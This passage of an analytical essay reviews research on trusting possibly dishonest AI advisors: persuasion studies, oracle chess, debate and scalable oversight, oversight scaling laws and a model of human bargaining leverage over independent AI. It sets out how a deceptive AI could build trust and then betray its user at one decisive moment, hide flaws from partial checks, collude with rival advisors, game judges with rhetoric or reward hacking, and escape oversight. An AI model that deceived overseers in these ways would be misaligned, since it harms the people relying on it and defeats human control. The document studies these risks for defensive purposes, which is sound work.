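If *q* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever *r* is, so she learns nothing about the advisor. Jones and colleagues set up their experiments this way. Participants were wrong on half of the first four questions, and the advisor agreed with them on half.

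People who know more about a subject can learn more about an advisor from how often it agrees with them. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect advisor on 80% of questions and with an always-wrong advisor on 20%. After about four questions, on average, the evidence favours the correct conclusion about the advisor by 20 to 1. Someone who is right only 60% of the time needs about 37 questions to reach the same odds.

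A dishonest advisor need not be wrong all the time. Even a person who is right 80% of the time needs roughly 300 questions to distinguish an advisor that is wrong once in ten questions from one that is never wrong. This estimate assumes that the advisor's errors are random, but a dishonest AI that can predict the person it advises will make them on questions where she is unsure.

### How much the truth helps

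People might do better by judging each piece of advice on its merits, since a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one. Across their combined experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. But participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their first answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong.

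The advantage also appeared only when people could discuss the question. In the third experiment, some participants got no conversation, only a one-line hint that named an answer. Among people without feedback who disagreed with the AI on one of the first four questions, these are the shares who changed their minds:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

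The conversation made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice, but it helped the good advice much more.

We can use these figures to ask when a person's own judgment of the arguments is worth having. Let *s* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. A person who never gives way is then right in a share 1 − *s* of them, and a person who always gives way is right in a share *s*. People who discuss the question and judge as these participants did are right in

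0.81*s* + 0.52(1 − *s*).

This beats both simple policies if *s*, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, is between about 37% and 73%. Above 73%, the person would get more answers right by always deferring to the AI. An honest AI that is far more capable than the person will often be above that limit. But a person who always defers will also defer when a dishonest AI gives bad advice on the one important question it has been waiting for.

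Participants who said they knew physics, logic or probability well answered more questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them as easily as it persuaded others. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The AI was also more successful in conversations that it opened with flattery, but flattery may not have been the cause, because the experiments did not vary it at random.

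Some falsehoods are hard to defend because anyone can check them. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. This protection may not last, since GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though that was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. On the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood.

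### Chess with an advisor that may want you to lose

Chess programs are far stronger than the best human players, so people can use chess to practise dealing with a far more capable advisor. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an AI oracle that suggests moves. A random draw decides whether the oracle is set to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the result of the draw, and a harmful oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it.

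Developers would first train AI systems in all the roles, including the player who receives the advice, because training takes millions of games. Humans could then take over as players. One useful result would be the minimum probability that the oracle is friendly at which a good player still listens to it. Miller and colleagues would consider a minimum of 40% worse news about future AI advisors than a minimum of 20%.

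If a hostile oracle suggested obviously bad moves, the player would notice and stop listening. It therefore has to suggest mostly good moves and steer the game towards a position in which a losing move looks good to a human, which requires understanding people as well as chess. This is risky, because the good moves may give the player a position strong enough to win without further help.

A friendly oracle's advice may be rejected too, because the best move can look strange to a suspicious human player. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that chess programs' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players, and recommends adapting these evaluations to weaker players. A friendly oracle may therefore do better to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player can understand.

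Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when a player can find out whether his oracle is friendly or hostile. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle names the great prize first. A hostile one has no reason to do the same, since a later lie could only keep the player from the small prize. If the first suggestion leads the player to the great prize, he can trust the second.

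Another version of the game adds a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but goes off only if the player opens its door second. A hostile oracle will give the player the great prize first to get him to open the trap's door next. Good advice therefore proves that the oracle is friendly only if a hostile oracle could not later make up for what it lost by giving that advice.

### Two games with human liars

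*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small test of this with human advisors. A weak player faced a chess program while three stronger players advised him. One advisor was honest and two wanted him to lose, and he did not know which was which. The advisors discussed each move with him in a group chat over about two and a half hours.

The player won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on a dishonest advisor being the honest one. That advisor had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray the player, but the program played so badly that he never got the chance. He did make up a warning that a promising queen move would get the queen trapped, while the honest advisor supported the move. Computer analysis later showed that the warning was correct, so the dishonest advisor had accidentally saved the player from a serious mistake.

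The player did well because he judged the moves instead of trying to work out who was lying. In his comments in *Deception Chess*, he said he found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. He also avoided positions that seemed risky, which helped against the liars. But late in the game, this caution led him to reject a pawn advance suggested by the honest advisor because it looked suspicious, though it would have led to a simple win.

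The player in the second game was new to chess, and his advisors were much stronger than those in the first. When he was running short of time, he took a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest advisor called it a horrible blunder, and he soon lost. Afterwards he was sure that the advisor who had suggested the capture was a liar, whereas the player who won the first game had misjudged his advisors.

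Two games are weak evidence, especially since the advisors were amateurs and the players differed in skill. But they suggest that a principal needs enough skill and time to compare the options. The first player had both, while the second had to rely on general principles and had no time to examine the move that lost him the game.

### How few moves matter

A hostile oracle could give good advice for most of a game if one bad move at the right moment were enough. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the effect of a few good moves. Two copies of a chess program played each other at the level of a human just past the beginner stage. A version of the program stronger than the world champion could choose a few moves for White. A win counted as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

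| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, when the immediate gain passes a fixed limit | 0.66 |
| One move, when waiting is unlikely to bring a bigger gain | 0.71 |
| Two moves, timed in the same way | 0.82 |

One well-timed move helped far more than five random ones. The effect would probably be smaller for human players, who are worse at turning an advantage into a win. Keren estimates that a single move would raise their average score to about 0.63.

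Keren studied help, so the claim that a few bad moves could do as much harm is an inference. A hostile advisor would have to persuade the player to make the bad move, whereas Keren's weaker program always played what the stronger one chose. But a single blunder can lose a winning game, so a bad move could do more damage than a good one can repair. If harm does depend on timing in this way, the share of good advice is a poor measure of how safe an advisor is, because an oracle that lies once in a 40-move game gives good advice 97.5% of the time and could still make the player lose.

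A city council that checks a random tenth of its AI advisor's recommendations has only a 10% chance of catching any one bad recommendation. It would do better to check every major decision and use random checks for the rest. But an AI that understands the city better than the council does may still find a major decision that looks minor to the council.

### How persuasive an AI can be

An advisor with something to hide also has to persuade people who question it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The experts included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a test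 where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

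False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So people notice how much evidence an advisor offers far more easily than they notice whether it is true.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot changed people's views much less in everyday use than in a single openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish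 from zero, though a broader measure of opinion did show a small shift. The openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

In most conversations, the covert chatbot had no opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. The covert chatbot's users were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

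The two results are consistent, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once a persuasive conversation starts, and Velez and colleagues measured how rarely one starts by itself. People who consult an advisor usually start that conversation themselves. A council that asks how much to spend on a wall, for example, has opened the subject and wants a full argument. If the AI used conversations about drainage to hint that the city should renew its contract, it would be raising a subject the council hadn't asked about, and the evidence suggests that it would achieve little.

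Neither study measured the harm an advisor can do. Both dealt with political opinions or donations, where there is often no correct answer. The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A temporary effect can still do harm, though, because a council needs to be persuaded only until it signs the contract for the wall.

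### What a principal can check

Whether people can learn how much to rely on an AI depends largely on how soon they find out that it was wrong. In the flood example, they would find out sooner for some kinds of advice than for others.

| Advice | When the council learns whether it was right | What it can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's river level | The next day | The forecast against the gauge |
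| Which pumps to replace first | After months or years, and luck plays a part | The age and fault records of the pumps |
| How high to build the wall | Perhaps never | Whether the design would have held in past floods |
| Whether to give up the river view for safety | Never, if residents disagree about what matters | What residents say when asked |

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, and that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late. Some outcomes also have many causes, so a person who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the AI's advice was to blame. The council should be most careful about treating the AI's good record on river levels as a reason to trust it about the wall. An AI that wanted to mislead the council would be accurate about the river, because the council would discover a lie about it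 by the next morning.

Some precautions don't require the council to match the AI's skill. The council can write down its own answer before hearing the AI's, to see how much the AI sways it. It can ask for a short reply and take a day to examine each claim, which removes the AI's advantage from length and speed. Outsiders can also send the AI the same questions every month and look for changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues suggest such audits because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. Because these audits look for changes, they can reveal a new slant but not an error that was there from the start.

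The strongest protection is to ask for advice whose result the council can test. Miller and colleagues give the example of a player who has to find the input that gives a formula its highest value. If he can easily calculate the value for any suggested input, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of his time. If he can do this only for some inputs, a friendly oracle will look for the best answer among those. Tests that cover only part of the problem are less safe, because a hostile oracle helping to design a bridge, for example, would look for a flaw that the player's tests don't reveal.

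The council could follow the same principle by accepting only wall designs that its own engineers can verify. These may cost more than the AI's best design. Suppose the restriction adds 10 million to the price, which counts as a loss of 100 points in the flood game, and the engineers catch every bad design. If the AI's goals are opposed to the council's, trusting it completely leads to an expected loss of about 5,833 points. The restriction cuts that loss to 833 points, the same as having no advisor. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the AI's goals are opposed to the council's is above about 2%.

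## Whether several advisors keep each other honest

A city council that can't check the design of a flood wall could ask a second AI to look for faults in it. A public chatbot offers little protection, because the first AI can predict its answer and plan around it. A rival AI with goals of its own might do better, since it could gain by exposing what the first AI hides.

### Two AIs that favour different drugs

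*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's goals are to help patients get better and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

Suppose every patient needs one of two drugs, A or B. The right drug is worth 10 points to the doctor and to both AIs, and the wrong drug is worth nothing. Each AI also gets 30 points whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

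| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Payoff of A's AI | Payoff of B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| B | A | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

Each AI would rather sell its own drug than see the patient cured. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 15, so the two biases cancel.

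Suppose 60 patients in 100 need drug A and the other 40 need drug B. If the doctor had only A's AI, it would reveal nothing, and she would prescribe A to everyone and be right 60 times. If she had only B's AI, it would recommend B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who don't, like the advisor that wanted every reservoir approved. She would follow its recommendations and again be right 60 times.

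Suppose the doctor consults both AIs, and each commits to a reporting rule that she knows. If neither reveals anything, everyone gets drug A and B's AI collects 600 points. It would collect 2,200 by telling the truth about every patient, so silence is not an equilibrium. In general, revealing the whole truth raises the AIs' combined payoff by twice as much as it raises the doctor's. So whenever she lacks information that matters, at least one AI gains by telling her. In every equilibrium, she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned advisor.

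This works only if the AIs react to each other. If each chose its rule as though it were the doctor's only advisor, she would still be right just 60 times. Collina and colleagues prove the same point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each ignore the other. The judge hears both and does no better than she would by convicting everyone.

The general condition is that some weighted mix of the advisors' goals comes close to the principal's. Let *u* be the principal's payoff and *U*ᵢ the payoff of advisor *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world

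|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*.

The principal then loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned advisor. She doesn't need to know the weights.

### What the principal has to do

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which make different demands on the principal.

| What the principal does | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Talks to every advisor, knows all their rules and draws the best possible conclusion | A perfectly aligned advisor could show her exactly which action is best |
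| Talks to every advisor, honestly reports how good each option seems to her, and picks the better-looking options more often | Her information and the advisors' largely overlap, and the conversation is long enough |
| Tests every advisor, then uses only the one that gives her the best results | Nothing further about the information, but she has to be able to measure the results |

Few people could work out the best response to several AIs' complete reporting rules. Honest reporting is easier, but the proof's worst-case bound on the length of the conversation is 600 trillion rounds, even with only ten options and a guarantee of an error below a tenth of the scale with 95% reliability. Real conversations may settle much sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

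Choosing the best advisor after a trial most closely resembles how a hospital buys software. An AI that loses the contract still has a stake in what the doctor prescribes, so it gains by offering her a slightly more honest rule for its advice than its rival does. The hospital can judge the trial by which patients recover, but a council choosing between two designers of flood walls would have to wait for a flood to compare their work.

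All three versions assume that the AIs commit to their rules. Collina and colleagues think this suits models that developers freeze before release, but they expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI systems remember more and adapt to their users.

### How close a mix of real models comes

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a person's goals better than any single model does. In a test on 1,000 ethical judgements, a language model told to use everyday common sense stood in for the person, and 100 other versions of the same model, with reworded instructions, stood in for the advisors. The best mix's average squared error was about 52% smaller than the best single version's. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average score, the reduction was about 71%. A mix of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion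 polls better than any one of the nine.

The weights were found using some of the right answers, and a plain average did much worse. For films, the plain average was worse than the best single version. The theorem requires only that good weights exist, so this doesn't undermine it. But the remaining error limits what the theorem guarantees, and these tests didn't measure whether the models would compete honestly.

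The researchers also computed equilibria for small simulated games in which the user picks the best of up to six advisors. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better. In most cases, just adding a second advisor helped significantly.

If every developer instead aims at the user's goals and misses at random, the errors average out with enough developers. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. With ten possible actions and ten possible states, it takes 415 advisors to be 95% sure that *ε* is at most 0.1, and even then the user could lose a fifth of the scale. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they use similar data and methods.

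### Debate before a weaker judge

The AIs in the drug example care about what the doctor prescribes, but *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed rewarding two AIs only for winning an argument. Both AIs answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one AI's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both AIs do best in equilibrium by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

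Suppose an AI says that the city needs a wall costing 60 million, based on a calculation that uses 1,000 facts. An opponent that has found a mistake can say which tenth of the calculation contains it, then which tenth of that part, and then which of the ten remaining facts is false. The council has to check only that fact, perhaps a single reading from the river gauge. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge under the original rules votes against any debater caught in a lie, so one false reading is enough to lose the debate.

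The method fails if the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose an AI claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The opponent can quickly establish that the number is not prime, so it knows that at least one of the 100 claims is false. But to say which one, it would have to find a factor, which can be too hard for either AI. The judge sees an opponent that objects to the conclusion but can't fault any step.

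Researchers have changed the rules to deal with such problems. The original theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions in which a far shorter computation is enough. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, the opponent estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, it can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Together these estimates imply that about one claim is false, so they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. The first AI has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the factor is either.

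### What happens when people judge

People seem to judge more accurately after reading a debate than after questioning a single advocate, but they still often choose wrongly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve among people who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer.

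A council that relied on one such judge would still be wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if it guessed. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debaters can also win with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so bad rhetoric might have less effect on average. But training an AI to win debates would also select for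 tricks that work.

### What happens when a weaker AI judges

People can't read every debate, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge some of them. Results so far are mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of why debate helps in some cases and not others. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also acted as a critic, and the weaker one judged. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers,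 and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after seeing the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a critic that is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers has little to add.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A council could therefore get much of the benefit of a debate by asking a second AI for one list of faults, as long as somebody checks the list.

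For training, it matters most whether an AI does better by arguing for the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measured how much more an AI persuaded a judge when it defended a correct answer instead of a wrong one. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. The advantage was smaller when the judge could question a single AI than when the judge heard no arguments at all. The test was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge.

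Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

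The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers expect most debate training to go wrong this way unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit also shortens good explanations, which matters more for a question about a flood wall than for a school problem.

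A judge that can't follow an argument may do better if the AIs don't argue to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AIs resolve their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. But a council that accepts whatever two AIs agree on has to trust that they don't share a bias.

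### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied them to games between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it. If the other AI is rated *D* points above the overseer at the game, the overseer wins with probability

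1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The probability is 50% for equal ratings, 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800.

Greater general capability helps an AI more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of four games. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
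|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

With a gap of 400 points, judges in a debate do barely better than guessing. Debate looks best only because a guess is right half the time. More encouragingly, the debate curves show that on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

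These estimates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers. People start with a weak AI they trust, which oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the last AI is 1,000 points above the first in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, that chance depends on how much the game favours an overseer against an equally capable AI.

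| Overseer's advantage over an equally capable AI | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 9% | 41% | 62% |
| 200 points | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A chain helps a great deal if checking is much easier than cheating, but if it is no easier, each additional step mostly adds another chance to fail. The calculation also assumes that each AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has been successfully overseen. A misaligned AI that got through early would then oversee all the later ones. Even the best figure in the table leaves a 38% chance of failure, which is far too high for an AI that controls a city's flood defences.

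### The adviser who disagrees in order to be noticed

Unlike a debate's judge, who examines the arguments, many clients go by which adviser was right last time, and a dishonest adviser can exploit this. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) studies two advisers who compete for a client's bets on whether a lottery will come up black or white. Both advisers see the same evidence and state a probability. After the draw, the client multiplies each adviser's weight by the square of the probability it gave to the winning colour, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The adviser with the higher weight places the next bet.

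Suppose the evidence gives black a 55% chance of winning, and the client follows an adviser with a weight of 0.8 and ignores another with a weight of 0.2. If the ignored adviser also says 55%, the weights don't change and the client keeps ignoring it. If it says 5%, it will probably be wrong and lose most of the little influence it had. But if white wins, which has a 45% chance, its weight rises to 0.53 and the client switches to it. An ignored adviser therefore gains by contradicting weak evidence with great confidence. Once the client has switched, that adviser does best by staying close to the truth.

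Seven studies tested a milder version on a total of 802 people. One computer-controlled adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when ignored it contradicted weak evidence with moderate confidence. The dishonest adviser was no more accurate than its rival, yet in six of the studies people chose it increasingly often over 20 rounds. The seventh study showed the same trend, but it may have been due to chance. Majority votes and pairs who discussed their choice also favoured the dishonest adviser. People were most likely to switch after a loss if the ignored adviser had disagreed with the one they had followed.

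This is compatible with the theorem about choosing the best advisor after a trial, because Collina's principal knows how well she would do on average with each advisor, while the people in these experiments reacted to the latest result. They could have protected themselves by scoring every forecast, including those they didn't follow. Under the quadratic rule, an advisor that believes the chance is 55% earns 0.505 points on average by saying so and 0.005 by saying 5%. A council can't score forecasts about the flood wall this way, so on that question an AI it has been ignoring could win its attention by confidently contradicting the current advisor.

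### Shared aims and shared mistakes

Competition between advisors does not protect against a bias they all share. Suppose a second AI also wants every reservoir above the city approved. Both can recommend the same mix of safe and unsafe projects that a single AI would, and neither gains by exposing the unsafe ones, so the council is no better off than it would be without advice. Adding more AIs with the same aim would not help, so the council would do better to add one that works for the people living below the dams.

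Rivals could also secretly agree to mislead the principal. In the drug example they would have no reason to, because their combined payoff is highest when every patient gets the right drug. Misleading the doctor therefore can't leave both companies better off, even if one pays the other. Two debaters that care only about winning can't both gain from an agreement either, since their game is zero-sum. Collusion becomes a danger when the advisors share an aim outside the game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Many experiments use two copies of one model as the debaters, and these would be especially likely to share such an aim if they had one.

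Even honest advisors can make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the council acts only when they agree. If their mistakes are independent, the shared answer is wrong 1.2% of the time. If half of each AI's mistakes come from a common source, such as the same faulty textbook, the shared answer is wrong 5.8% of the time. The council can look for shared mistakes by testing both AIs on questions whose answers it already knows. But it can't check their advice on the height of the wall this way, and if both AIs learned the same wrong theory of rare floods, their agreement would make the council more confident in the mistake.

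## What humans could do if they refused the advice

If a city council can't check its AI's advice, and a second AI may share the first one's mistakes, the council can still stop following the advice or switch the AI off. How much this protects the city depends on what would happen to the city afterwards.

Suppose the city has let an AI spend the flood budget, and the council can only choose each year whether to keep it. The city's own hydrologists used to make the decision, with an average loss of 200 points. If they still work there, the council will switch the AI off once it overspends by more than about 14 million, because overspending by 14 million loses 196 points (14²). If the city has dismissed them, switching the AI off means spending 50 million whatever the river needs, which loses 833 points. The council then does better to keep an AI that overspends by 28 million, even though this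 loses 784 points a year, almost four times the hydrologists' average loss.

An AI that aims for higher spending can get twice as much extra spending from a council with no hydrologists as from one that has them. The hydrologists can therefore save the city up to 588 points a year, even if nobody asks for their opinion.

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if the two stop cooperating. For the council, that is a loss of 200 points if it has kept its hydrologists and 833 if it hasn't. A city that has dismissed its experts can't return to its situation before AI just by refusing the advice. A council that can always refuse will never do worse than its disagreement point, but it may do much worse than it did before AI.

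### How long people keep their leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this distinction to humanity as a whole. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Some people hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that both stay better off than they would be alone. The paper tests that hope with a bargaining model.

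Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.632. Suppose AI raises *s* to 5. A share of 0.2 then gives humans the same payoff as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, and any larger share makes them better off.

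The AI's output is its capability, *κ*, multiplied by its share, as long as humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it uses. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction *θ* of this amount. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

An AI that does not care about humans will compare its output with and without their help. Without their help, but with all the resources, it produces *κθ*. If it cooperates and leaves humans a share *x*, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*), so it gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Since humans need a share of 0.2, exchange can leave both sides better off only while the AI's independence, *θ*, is below 0.8. Capability, *κ*, cancels out of the comparison, so even a thousandfold increase in it does not affect whether the AI gains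 from cooperation unless it also makes the AI more independent.

Humans can also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails, for example by shutting down data centres. If *γ* is the damage as a fraction of the AI's greatest possible output, the AI will accept a human share of up to about 1 − *θ* + *γ*. At an independence of 0.9, people who could destroy 15% of its output could in principle keep a quarter of the resources. Against a fully independent AI, they would have to threaten more than 20% of its output to keep their fifth. A fixed amount of damage gives them less leverage as the AI produces more. Destroying five units of output halves what an AI with capability 10 can make, but reduces the output of one with capability 100 by only 5%.

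### A peaceful agreement can still be a bad one

Even when a good agreement is possible, humans may not get it. In Mohseni's model, the two sides settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, with each gain weighted by bargaining power. The AI's bargaining power, *p*, stands for advantages such as patience and speed. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5 and it needs humans to have at least a twentieth of the resources. Suppose also that if bargaining failed, humans would lose half of their old payoff and the AI would suffer no damage.

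| AI's bargaining power | Human share of resources | Human payoff compared with life before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 111% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 77% |
| Close to 1 | 8% | 50% |

Humans are right to accept all three agreements, because refusing would leave them with 50%. But only the first leaves them better off than they were before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans just enough to keep them from refusing, and in this example it would do so even if it depended on them completely. When Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, an exchange that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37% if the AI did not care about humans at all. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, so they are not probabilities.

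The model also overstates humans' bargaining power by treating humanity as one bargainer. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. One city among thousands is in this position. In a computed example, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. Even with no alignment at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95% need the AI to be highly aligned when its independence is only 0.5, mainly because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

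### When alignment has to replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't damage it, anything it leaves them reduces its own output, so it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight *α* that the AI puts on the human payoff. It puts the remaining 1 − *α* on its own output.

Leaving humans a fifth of the resources costs the AI 0.2*κ* in output and gives humans a payoff of 0.632. The AI is willing to do this only if 0.632*α* is at least 0.2*κ*(1 − *α*), which gives

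*α* ≥ 0.2*κ*/(0.2*κ* + 0.632).

| AI's capability | Minimum alignment, however the two sides bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A more capable AI gives up more by leaving people the same fifth, so it has to care about them more to do so. The exact figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, so 0.97 does not mean that developers have to get 97% of human values right. Whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows and everything else stays fixed.

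An AI might also care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as approval ratings. If only half of that measure tracks welfare, an AI with an alignment of 0.97 behaves like one with an alignment of 0.94, which is too low at a capability of 100.

### Promises from a party that will later be stronger

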